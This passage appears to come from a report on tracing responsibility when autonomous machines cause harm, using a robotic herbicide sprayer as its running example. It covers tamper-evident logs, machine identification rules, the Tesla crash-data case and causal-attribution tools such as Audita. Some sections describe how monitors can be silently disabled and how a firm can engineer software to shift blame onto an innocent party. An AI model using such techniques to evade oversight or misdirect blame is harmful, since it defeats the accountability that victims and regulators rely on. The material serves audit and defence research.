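2. Combine a and b to get H(a, b).
3. Combine that with H(c, d) and compare the result with the lodged root.

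Proving that a record belongs to a set of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. A set of a million therefore needs about 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes total 640 bytes, whereas a million of the 200-byte records would take up 200 MB.

The proof also establishes the record's position in the tree, so if the expert asks for every record from the ten minutes the sprayer spent near the boundary, she can see whether one is missing. She could not check the other records using a proof for just one.

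### An unaltered record can still be wrong

These methods can show that a record is unchanged since someone hashed or signed it, but not that it was true or complete when written. If a dirty wind gauge read 2.8 metres per second in a wind of 6.8, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. Records would also pass every check if they had never included wind readings, or if the contractor had unplugged the recorder for an hour. Regular "heartbeat" entries would at least make the hour's gap visible.

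The official copy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) shows how little a signature covers. It ends with a statement, dated 19 December 2025, in which the Government Publishing Office attests that the document has not been altered since the office released it. The judge had signed the order eight months earlier. The attestation does not cover how the file was handled before its release or whether the judge's decision was correct.

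A hash also cannot recover lost data. If the contractor wipes the recorder, the inspectorate's 32-byte hash shows that a log once existed, but nobody can reconstruct the log from it. Protecting against loss requires a second copy, preferably held by someone else.

### Two designs from 2026

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make both the writing and the storage of the record more trustworthy. The first, Sharif's agent audit trail, is an individual proposal with no IETF endorsement. It covers software agents built on large language models, so a robot maker would have to adapt it. Competing proposals include a draft on the IETF's site for linking an agent's intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

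Sharif's first version, posted in March, specified the hash chain and optional signatures. The August revision added rules about when to write a record and who should write it. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an agent would have to record its authorisation before any action that changes something outside itself, and record the result afterwards. Sharif argues that a log written only afterwards cannot show that anyone checked the action beforehand. On the sprayer, an entry would precede each opening of a nozzle, so some record of the action would remain even if a crash or a deliberate interruption followed a moment later.

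The revision allows agents with weaker forms of identification to write their own records, but calls these records weaker evidence because an agent could omit or alter entries. For other agents, it recommends a separate recording component with its own signing key. Where strong integrity matters, it also recommends keeping two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and one that accepts new entries but no edits. Someone other than the agent's operator should run the second copy, and regular comparisons should reveal any differences.

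Some of the draft's privacy rules would make the log less useful to the neighbour. Records must contain hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the data. A hash of a camera frame can confirm that the frame is genuine, but only if somebody has kept the frame elsewhere. Hashing also may not keep simple inputs private. A wind reading to one decimal place has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone could hash them all to find the match.

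The draft also lets operators erase a record to comply with privacy law and leave in its place a marker with the original hash, the time of deletion and a stated reason. The neighbour could see that the contractor had deleted something, but could not check from the log whether the reason was genuine. For high-risk systems, Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, twice the six-month minimum that the draft attributes to EU law.

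The other proposal, *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), covers mobile robots in industrial plants. It specifies an Independent Conformance Monitor, a component that produces evidence of how a machine behaved, and sets eleven requirements, each with a test that a third party can carry out. Because of its response time, the monitor stays outside any loop in which the robot must react quickly, so it can check and record what the controller does without having to steer or brake. Because the two are separate, a fault in the controller need not corrupt the evidence about it, unless both rely on the same faulty sensors.

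The proposal also identifies ways an independent monitor can fail. The smallest deviation it can detect depends on its calibration, and averaging more readings does not help. If a wind gauge always reads one metre per second too low, the average of a thousand readings will be too low by the same amount.

A bad reference taken during start-up can be worse, because it can disable a check without warning. Suppose the monitor sets its normal range for pump pressure while the pump is still starting and its pressure is swinging widely. It might then accept almost any pressure for the rest of the night and produce a log that appears to show compliance. A hash chain would preserve that log without revealing the problem. The proposal includes no empirical validation, so how well such a monitor works in practice is unknown.

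### Custody in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows how a record can become unavailable without anyone altering its contents. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

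*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how the car's computer compiled a "snapshot" of data from the crash and sent it to Tesla. Once Tesla's system confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. After that, preserving the evidence depended mainly on Tesla, which the victims might sue.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

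The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic data but not the snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' hacker, known online as greentheonly, objected, and their forensic engineer testified that starting the unit could trigger software updates that put the snapshot at risk. Working from a forensic copy, greentheonly found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received them.

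Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found in April 2025 that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along. The plaintiffs asked her to enter judgment against the company or treat the alleged defect as established. She refused, because she found negligence rather than deliberate withholding and the plaintiffs had the data in time for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and testing the data.

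Accounts differ on what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. According to Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, the manager of Tesla's Autopilot team said that it was probably deleted or removed by accident, but did not know how or why.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that there was no cover-up and that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed the relevant data were neither deleted nor corrupted. It also argued that its handling of data after the crash was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that evidence about that handling had prejudiced the jury.

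The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

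In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in July. The case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

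A hash chain in the car would not have made Tesla's search more thorough. But if the car had sent the snapshot's hash to an outside party on the night of the crash, the plaintiffs could have shown in 2023 that the snapshot existed. They still would have needed a copy, which they got because the police had kept the computers. The neighbour has no third party holding the sprayer's records, and the contractor may send the sprayer out again the next evening.

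Stronger security could make it harder for people in her position to recover data. Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that after a similar accident today, "I won't be able to extract the data." Encryption that prevents the contractor from editing the sprayer's log could also prevent the neighbour's expert from reading it, unless someone outside the firm holds a key.

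## Identifying the machine, its software and the responsible party

Even an unaltered log can help the neighbour only if it links the physical machine to the software version and settings it was running at the time, and to the person or firm responsible for it.

The machine, its software and the responsible party change at different speeds. A sprayer keeps one serial number for life, but its software may change every few weeks, and a hired machine can have a new operator the next day. A useful entry therefore states the period it covers, for example "sprayer 0417, software 5.2, wind limit 4 m/s, run by the contractor from 21:00 on Tuesday to 05:00 on Wednesday". The ethical black box draft keeps only one record of the robot's details and its responsible person. If somebody updates that record when the sprayer changes hands, a neighbour may be unable to find out who was responsible before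 the change.

Her complaint can fail if the machine, its software or the responsible party is not identified. Without the machine's identity, the contractor could produce a clean log from a different sprayer that was ten miles away that night.

Now suppose she has the right log but not the software version or settings. The weed detector gave one camera frame near her boundary a score of 0.7, and the nozzle opens when the score passes a threshold that the contractor can adjust. If the threshold was 0.6 that night and the contractor has since raised it to 0.9, her expert could run the same frame on the same sprayer and wrongly conclude that it would not have sprayed.

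If only the responsible party is missing, she may have a serial number but not know whom to contact. The sprayer's plate gives the manufacturer's name and address, as EU law requires. But the manufacturer may have sold the machine to a leasing company years ago and not know who was running it that night.

### Remote ID for drones

Drones have one of the most developed systems for identifying a machine from a distance. FAA's *RemoteID Final Rule* (2021), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires most drones to broadcast identifying data by radio while they fly. Rupprecht Law, a law firm that writes about drone rules, lists what a drone with built-in Remote ID transmits:

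- its serial number, or a temporary "session ID"
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of the control station
- the time and any emergency status

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which transmits the take-off point instead of the control station's position. The signal probably uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so most phones within range can receive it.

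Anyone who picks up the signal can see an identifier. According to the FAA, the broadcast contains no name or address, and only the FAA and law enforcement agencies can match the identifier to a registration. Car number plates work in much the same way in many countries, where anyone can read the plate but the authorities control access to the owner's details.

If a drone had sprayed the herbicide, the neighbour could have learned its serial number and the position of whoever was controlling it, which might have led her to the contractor's van. But she would have had to be awake, within range and looking at her phone during the flight. When she noticed the damage a week later, the signal would have been lost unless somebody's receiver had saved it. The FAA had proposed that drones also report over the internet, which could have left a central record, but it dropped that requirement from the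 final rule.

She could still have passed a saved serial number to the police. But in June 2024 the GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still developing an interface to give police the registration details. The GAO recommended that the FAA set a timeline for the interface, produce guidance for police, and find a way to provide real-time data on drones over a network. The FAA agreed. These findings don't show how many drones broadcast a correct identifier.

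### Tracking, cost and false identifiers

Some drone owners object that Remote ID lets strangers track them. The drone's serial number stays the same from flight to flight, so someone with several receivers could link a pilot's flights. The control station's position also shows where the pilot is standing, which may be in their own garden, and withholding the pilot's name does little to hide that location.

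Session IDs are meant to address part of this objection. The FAA plans to let some operators broadcast a session ID instead of the serial number, and only the FAA and police could match it to a registration. This would make flights harder to link but would not hide the pilot's position. It could also prevent a neighbour from noticing that the same drone had flown over her garden three nights in a row. A US federal appeals court answered the objection more directly in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), holding that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drones during flight.

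Hobbyists also object to the cost, especially for older and home-built drones with no transmitter. The FAA's rules reduce the cost by letting a recreational flyer move one broadcast module between drones and by exempting recreational drones that weigh 250 grams or less. Flyers can also go without Remote ID inside FAA-approved areas, though this helps members of a flying club more than somebody who flies alone from a nearby field.

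False identifiers are a harder problem because the required data do not include a digital signature. Someone who receives a message on a phone cannot tell whether it came from the drone overhead or from a cheap transmitter nearby. The FAA requires manufacturers to make their equipment resistant to tampering, which makes a factory-built drone harder to alter but does not stop people from sending false messages from their own devices. Signing each message would expose most forgeries, but someone would have to issue and manage keys for every drone. Without signatures, police can compare the broadcast position with what they see in the sky, and should treat the serial number as a lead to check.

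### Plates on sidewalk robots

Sidewalk delivery robots often have a simpler form of identification. Some US states, including Virginia and Florida, require a marker with a unique number and the name and contact details of the robot's owner or operator. A pedestrian hit by a robot can read the marker and call the company without a receiver or help from the police.

A plate with contact details works on sidewalk robots because they are slow, close to people and usually run by businesses. Nobody could read a phone number on a drone 100 metres up, and publishing a company's contact details is less intrusive than publishing a hobbyist's. A plate can still be false or too dirty to read, and it leaves no record of who was nearby or when.

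The sprayer is also slow and run by a business, so a plate would suit it. But the neighbour was asleep when it came, and it had gone by morning. A sign on the field gate with the contractor's name, the date and the product used might have helped her more.

### Identity codes for humanoid robots

China has begun to give individual humanoid robots an identity code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes the 29 digits:

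| Part of the code | Digits | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | Place of origin |
| Manufacturer | 4 | The company that made the robot |
| Model | 6 | The product model and its technical specifications |
| Serial number | 17 | The individual robot |

Someone who comes across a robot in the street is supposed to be able to scan its code with a phone and see the manufacturer, model and production date. By June 2026, this identification scheme covered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

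The scheme so far rests on group standards, which industry bodies issue and companies generally adopt by choice, so it is not yet a compulsory national register. Mandatory national standards are in development. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) also describes dedicated robot "ID cards" as still to come.

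The manufacturer's code has no digits for the operator or the software version. Guangming Daily suggests that the code will make it immediately clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. That may be true if a badly made joint fails, but if a shopping centre hires a robot and its staff send it into a crowd, the code identifies the manufacturer, not the shopping centre.

A pilot scheme in Hubei province would also link a robot's code to its logs and maintenance records, which operators could use to find a fault and determine liability, according to Humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*.

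The United States and Europe have no equivalent system, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. They do register some machines that may be autonomous, such as cars, but usually not a sprayer that never leaves the fields. No country appears to require registration of every kind of robot.

### Software under EU machinery law

A serial number stays the same when the software changes, so the record must identify the software separately. Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and be able to show this information at any time in an accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in the software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration.

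Covering legitimate changes matters because most changes are routine. Even if the contractor was entitled to raise the sprayer's wind limit from 4 to 7 metres per second before starting work, the sprayer would still have to hold evidence of the change. Another part of the Annex requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine's sale, kept for five years after each upload. This log could be kept years longer than the wind and nozzle readings.

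Section 1.1.9 does not specify what the evidence must contain, so a manufacturer might argue that a dated line reading "configuration changed" is enough. The neighbour could not learn from that line what the old wind limit was or who changed it.

The duty to identify software is also limited to software needed for safe operation. A wind limit probably qualifies, but a manufacturer might argue that the weed detector does not, because it mainly determines how much herbicide the farmer saves. The list could then omit the version of the detector that opened the nozzle beside the beans.

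A developer can change a file without changing the version number. A hash of the program files and the network's weights would identify the exact copy, but her expert would still need that copy to run the frame again.

### Traffic violations by driverless cars

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a self-driving Jaguar after an illegal U-turn and found nobody in the driver's seat. *No box for robot* (Mixon, 2026) explains that the officers were stuck because, although police can leave a parking ticket on a windscreen, they can only issue a ticket for a moving violation if there is somebody to accuse.

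A Texas statute, the Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, treats the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, but citations go to the company authorised to run a commercial driverless service or, for other automated vehicles, to the owner. A private owner could therefore get a ticket for a mistake by the manufacturer's software. Each authorised company also receives a unique operating number. The authorisation requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

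Citing a driverless car takes more work than ticketing a human driver. Police in Austin must describe the violation in a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court. They had issued only six citations to driverless cars for moving violations, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026).

The Austin school district's police department issued 25 tickets to the robotaxi company Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every one on time. The tickets reached the right company, but its cars kept committing violations. Waymo also refused a request to pause its service while children were arriving at and leaving school.

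Besides issuing tickets, Texas can restrict or withdraw a company's authorisation. It must first find that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The company then gets a chance to correct the problem and must explain how it did so, for example by identifying specific adjustments to the driving system.

California sends driverless cars' traffic violations to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which controls the manufacturer's permit. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The DMV regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the notice to include the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send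 the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the notice as a way for police to "cite" companies, but Mixon points out that it is neither a citation nor a fine. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) found no specified penalties and no clear account of what the department would do with a notice. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and only the manufacturer has to forward it, so the department may rely on a company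 to report its own violation.

An officer at the roadside cannot see which software a car is running, and the notice does not have to include it. After an incident, the department can ask the manufacturer for the vehicle identification number, the software version, the time and coordinates, and any steps taken to prevent another incident. A credible report from the public can prompt such a request. The reply would identify the car, its software and the responsible party at the time of the incident. A company that fails to respond could lose its permit.

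The department can also restrict how many of a company's cars operate, and where and when. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The restriction covers Waymo's whole fleet, which makes sense if its cars share software, because a fault in three of them may well exist in the rest.

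The contractor needs no such permit for its sprayer. But many countries license people who apply pesticides professionally, so an inspector might be able to act against the firm without any special power over its robot.

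## Tracing a harm back through many machines and firms

The contractor is the obvious party to inspect or claim against, but other firms' software may also have affected the night's work. Suppose the farmer's and the contractor's planning software each ordered the sprayer to treat the strip beside the boundary, and the software company's dispatch program merged the two orders into one command. Another firm's weather service was supposed to send a stop order if the wind rose above a set limit. A complete log could list all these messages in order, timed to the second, without showing which of them caused the damage.

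### Why the order of events is not enough

Lawyers often begin with the "but-for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one command leads to one accident, but it fails for the two orders because either was enough to make the sprayer treat the strip. Without the farmer's order, the sprayer would still have followed the contractor's, and vice versa, so neither order counts as a cause under the test.

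The log can also include orders that had no effect. Perhaps the farmer's order arrived at 01:00 and lapsed while the sprayer was refilling with its nozzles locked. The sprayer then carried out the contractor's order, which arrived at 02:00. The two entries look alike, but only the contractor's order put herbicide near the beans.

The cause of a harm may also be missing from the log. If the wind rose to 6.8 metres per second and the weather service never sent its stop order, the log has no entry for that failure. A reader will find the sprayer's commands and may well blame the sprayer.

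Several methods for explaining failures in groups of AI agents name a single culprit. Often a language model judges the transcript, picking the agent and the step at fault. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that on Who&When, a standard set of failures, the best judges found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no reading of a finished transcript can separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They call instead for an experiment known as a *counterfactual replay*, which restores the system to an earlier moment, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the system run on.

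Replay that changes only one thing at a time does not solve the problem of the two orders. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues' *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a single step and re-runs everything after it. A step scores one if any replacement turns the failure into a success and zero otherwise, so both orders would score zero.

### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen's system, Audita, is meant for fleets of robots that take commands from AI planners. It combines tamper-evident records with a form of replay that can handle shared causes, cancelled commands and omissions. It works in six steps:

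1. **Sign and cite.** Every program signs its messages. Each message lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it is meant to have. A recorder seals the messages in batches under a Merkle root.
2. **Define the harm.** Someone states the harm as a condition that a computer can check against the record, such as "herbicide landed outside the field". Audita then follows the citations backwards to collect the messages that could have led to it.
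3. **Check the effect.** Audita drops any command whose intended effect never occurred or never contributed to the harm. The farmer's 01:00 order would go at this point.
4. **Search for causes.** Audita looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. If a registered duty required a stop order, the search also tests what would have happened had somebody sent it.
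5. **Replay.** Audita re-runs the incident with the proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin fixed in advance.
6. **Give a verdict.** For each party, Audita reports which duties applied, whether the party broke one, how far it contributed to the harm, and how serious the harm was. It finds a party culpable only if that party both broke a duty and contributed.

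The contribution is a number between zero and one:

grade = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

X* is the smallest set of messages whose removal prevents the harm. W* is the set of other facts, if any, that the test must hold fixed as they were on the night. The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. A party with messages in several such causes receives the highest of its grades.

For the two sufficient orders, the search amounts to filling in this table:

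| Farmer's order | Contractor's order | Does the sprayer treat the strip? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | Yes, as happened |
| Removed | Sent | Yes |
| Sent | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

Only removing both orders prevents the harm, so X* contains two messages. W* is empty because nothing else had to be held fixed. The grade is 1/(2 + 0), so the farmer's software and the contractor's software each receive one half. With three sufficient orders, each would receive one third.

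The dispatch program and the sprayer each receive a grade of one, because removing either one's message would have kept the herbicide off the strip. Audita labels them "conduits" because they faithfully passed on what they received. The four grades add up to three rather than one, so they are not shares of the blame that a court could use to divide the bill for the beans. Du and Chen intend the grades as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts to weigh.

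### Disputes over the grade

The grades of one half depend on the dispatch program citing both orders. If it cited only the contractor's, Audita would discard the farmer's order in step 3 and give the contractor's software a grade of one. The software company therefore supplies the citations that determine whether the contractor's grade is one half or one, and it may have customers on one side of the dispute.

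*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that those suspected of causing a harm also produce the record of it. In its design, independent recording components label where each piece of information came from, and a program's account of its own reasoning does not count as evidence of a cause. This would make the dispatch program's citations less decisive.

Sardianos and colleagues also object to using this kind of grade with the definition of causation that Audita adopts. Suppose, for example, that the contractor's program sends the order, but a backup program would have sent the same order if the first had not. Without the first order, the backup would have sent its own, and the strip would still have been sprayed. To show that the first order was a cause, the test has to hold the backup inactive, as it was that night. Audita's formula counts the backup in W* and gives the order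 a grade of one half. The older measure of responsibility counts only facts that the test changes from what actually happened. There are none here, so the order would get a grade of one.

That seems the better answer, since only one order was sent. Sardianos and colleagues would report the number of frozen facts separately rather than call it a degree of responsibility. Du and Chen maintain that their formula recovers the older measure. The disagreement does not affect their published results, because W* is empty in every type of incident they tested.

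A firm might exploit redundancy on purpose. If it spreads a harmful task over several interchangeable programs, each can truthfully claim that the harm would have happened without it. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering" and propose a score to expose it:

score = (V(all) − sum of V(each)) / V(all)

V is how much removing the programs in question lowers the probability of harm. For the two planning programs, removing both prevents the harm but removing only one has no effect, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, which means the harm came from the combination. If the programs had worked in sequence, so that removing either would have prevented the harm, the score would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

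The score also depends on who or what the analyst includes. Adding the dispatch program, whose removal alone would have prevented the harm, lowers the first score from 1 to 0.

### Results in simulation

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The responsibility error is the distance between the grades a method reports and the true grades.

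| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each party's contribution over many combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error is less than a third of the judge's, but the comparison favours Audita in two ways. First, the "true" grades come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. Under that theory, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of the 145 failures, so a judge that could name only one of them was bound to lose points. Second, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might do better. Shapley values came closer to Audita's results, and did better than Audita when the teams ran on a much smaller model.

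The second test, CulpaBench, is closer to the sprayer example. It contains more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly in every type of incident, including those with two sufficient commands. A separate program that shares none of Audita's code computed the correct answers from the same definitions. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Audita applies its definitions correctly, but it does little to show that a court would agree with them. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched human participants' judgements of responsibility.

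The most useful result is that Audita never named a culprit in 300 incidents that had an outside cause and were nobody's fault. The language-model judges named one every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An operator that relied on such a judge after a freak gust of wind might blame whichever firm appeared most often in the log.

The judges also did poorly when the harm came from an omission. In 74 further incidents, a moving robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent a halt order. Audita identified the missing order as the only cause. The judges selected an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to send the order as a candidate.

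Omissions matter more in practice than pairs of commands that would each have caused the harm alone. Du and Chen based their incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace safety agencies. Eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor or a power supply that nobody had locked off. Another seven involved a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance, which the benchmark also treats as a missing halt. None involved two causes that were each enough to produce the harm. Du and Chen took that pattern from legal and philosophical writing, and included it because any system of graded responsibility has to handle it.

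Audita's advantage disappears with an ordinary log. On the Who&When failures, which nobody can re-run and whose messages are unsigned, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while the judges, using the same language model, did so between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time. The neighbour's expert would face much the same problem if the sprayer had only a conventional recorder.

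### Influence outside the record, and replays that drift

Audita can trace only influence that passes through the recorded channel. If the farmer phoned the contractor and told it to finish before the rain, the call would not appear in the record, and the programs' messages would seem to explain everything. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the channel in simulation, about 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible. This left the verdict incomplete, but none of the missing responsibility shifted onto innocent parties.

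A search that finds no cause should therefore not clear anyone outright. Sardianos and colleagues would report that the search found no cause up to a stated size, and would never call this an exoneration. Du and Chen do exonerate parties, but state that the exoneration holds only on the certified evidence.

The method also needs components that behave the same way when an engineer runs them again. An onboard weed detector with saved weights nearly meets this requirement, but a planner that runs on a shared server is harder to reproduce. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment that sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different replies. The replies varied because of how busy the server was. For such systems, Audita can only repeat the replay many times and report a statistical result.

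A system restored from a saved state can diverge from its original run even when the saved state looks perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each state and compared them with the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

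The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so every copy started from the same wrong place. Saving that position made all 24 match. An investigator would have missed the error by comparing replays only with each other, or by checking only the final score, which never changed.

An incident in a field is harder still to replay, because nobody can reproduce the wind. An engineer would have to combine the sprayer's recorded commands with a computer model of droplet drift, and the contractor could dispute the model. Audita's experiments avoided this difficulty because they ran in a simulation that the researchers could restart. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots. They also exclude harm that builds up gradually with no definite start, which would rule out damage to a neighbour's soil over many seasons.

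Computing time limits how many messages the search can consider. Each extra candidate message roughly doubles the time, from 0.9 seconds for eight candidates to about a minute for 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. The effect check would first remove many messages, but a night's work by several firms' programs could easily leave more than 14.

### Who writes the duties

Signatures do not stop a participant from misbehaving under its own name. The dispatch program's developer could write it to open the nozzles only after receiving a routine message from the weather service, and to record that message as the reason. The spraying would not have happened without the message, so the weather service would get a grade of one even though it had only done its job.

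Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents, and the attacks raised the innocent party's grade to one every time. Audita identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had broken no duty.

This protection makes the list of duties very important. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the sprayer's case, the wind was 6.8 metres per second and the contractor had raised the limit from 4 to 7. With the same log, replay and grade, the contractor complied if the registered duty is "close the nozzles above the configured limit", but broke the duty if it is "close the nozzles above 4 metres per second".

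Du and Chen conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard used to reach it. The neighbour could then see which limit applied, but would have no say in it. In their design, the operator, the vendors and the insurer jointly sign the record, and a regulator receives copies of the Merkle root, but neighbours have no role. The operator also declares which outcomes count as harmful, and could list "the sprayer hit a person" and "the job missed its deadline" but leave out herbicide on other people's land. Herbicide on the neighbour's land would then not trigger an Audita investigation.

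The duties are further limited to those a program can check using only a party's own signed messages, its missing messages and the information it had received. "Keep the nozzles closed within five metres of the boundary" qualifies if the record includes positions. "Do not damage the neighbour's beans" does not qualify, because no message describes the beans. This restriction prevents one firm from establishing another's breach merely by asserting it, but it also means that the neighbour's own statement about damage she saw could not establish a breach.

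Some harm will therefore have no culprit under the rules. Suppose the weed detector followed every duty but mistook a bean plant for a weed. Audita would report that the software contributed to the harm but was not culpable. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every mistake that causes harm. Clearing the software is reasonable if the aim is to find negligence, but it would serve the neighbour badly if compensation depended on culpability. The neighbour would be better served if the law held the operator liable regardless of fault.

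A regulator could write some of the duties instead of the firms. It could require wind limits, distances from boundaries and warnings to neighbours, and forbid an operator from loosening these requirements without notice. Whoever drafts the list would also have to decide whether to include land and wildlife.

### An idle step can score the same as a decisive one

Replay can mislead even when the record is honest and everyone agrees on the duties. Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps, simple enough to work out by hand. The steps are abstract, but they can stand for stages in the sprayer's work:

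- **Step 0:** The software picks a radio channel for its status reports. This has no effect on the spraying.
- **Step 1:** The weed map says whether there are tall weeds at the boundary (1) or not (0).
- **Step 2:** The software picks a file name, which also has no effect.
- **Step 3:** The controller opens the boundary nozzle (1) or keeps it closed (0). It follows the map nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite.

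In the model, each of the first three steps is a coin toss. The map matters twice, because it sets the height of the spray boom directly and also guides the nozzle. The drift score gives equal weight to both:

drift = 0.5 × map + 0.5 × nozzle

That night, the map value was 1 and the nozzle opened, so the drift score was 1. To measure a step's effect, an engineer repeatedly resamples that step's output at random, reruns every later step, and compares the average drift score with the actual score of 1.

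A fresh draw of the weed map gives 1 half the time, so the nozzle opens half the time and the average drift is 0.5. The measured effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. The radio channel itself changes nothing, but redrawing it also redraws the map, which comes later. The average drift is again 0.5, so the radio channel also scores −0.50.

The other pair matches too. Redrawing the file name leaves the map at 1 but also causes the nozzle command to be redrawn. The nozzle opens nine times in ten, so the average drift is 0.95 and the effect is −0.05, the same as redrawing the nozzle command itself. Mahale proves that these matches occur on every run of the chain, so collecting more replays would not remove them.

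Reusing the random numbers from the original night in every later step solves this problem. Redrawing the radio channel then leaves the map and the nozzle unchanged.

| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with the original randomness | Direct effect, with later steps held as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Radio channel | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Weed map | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
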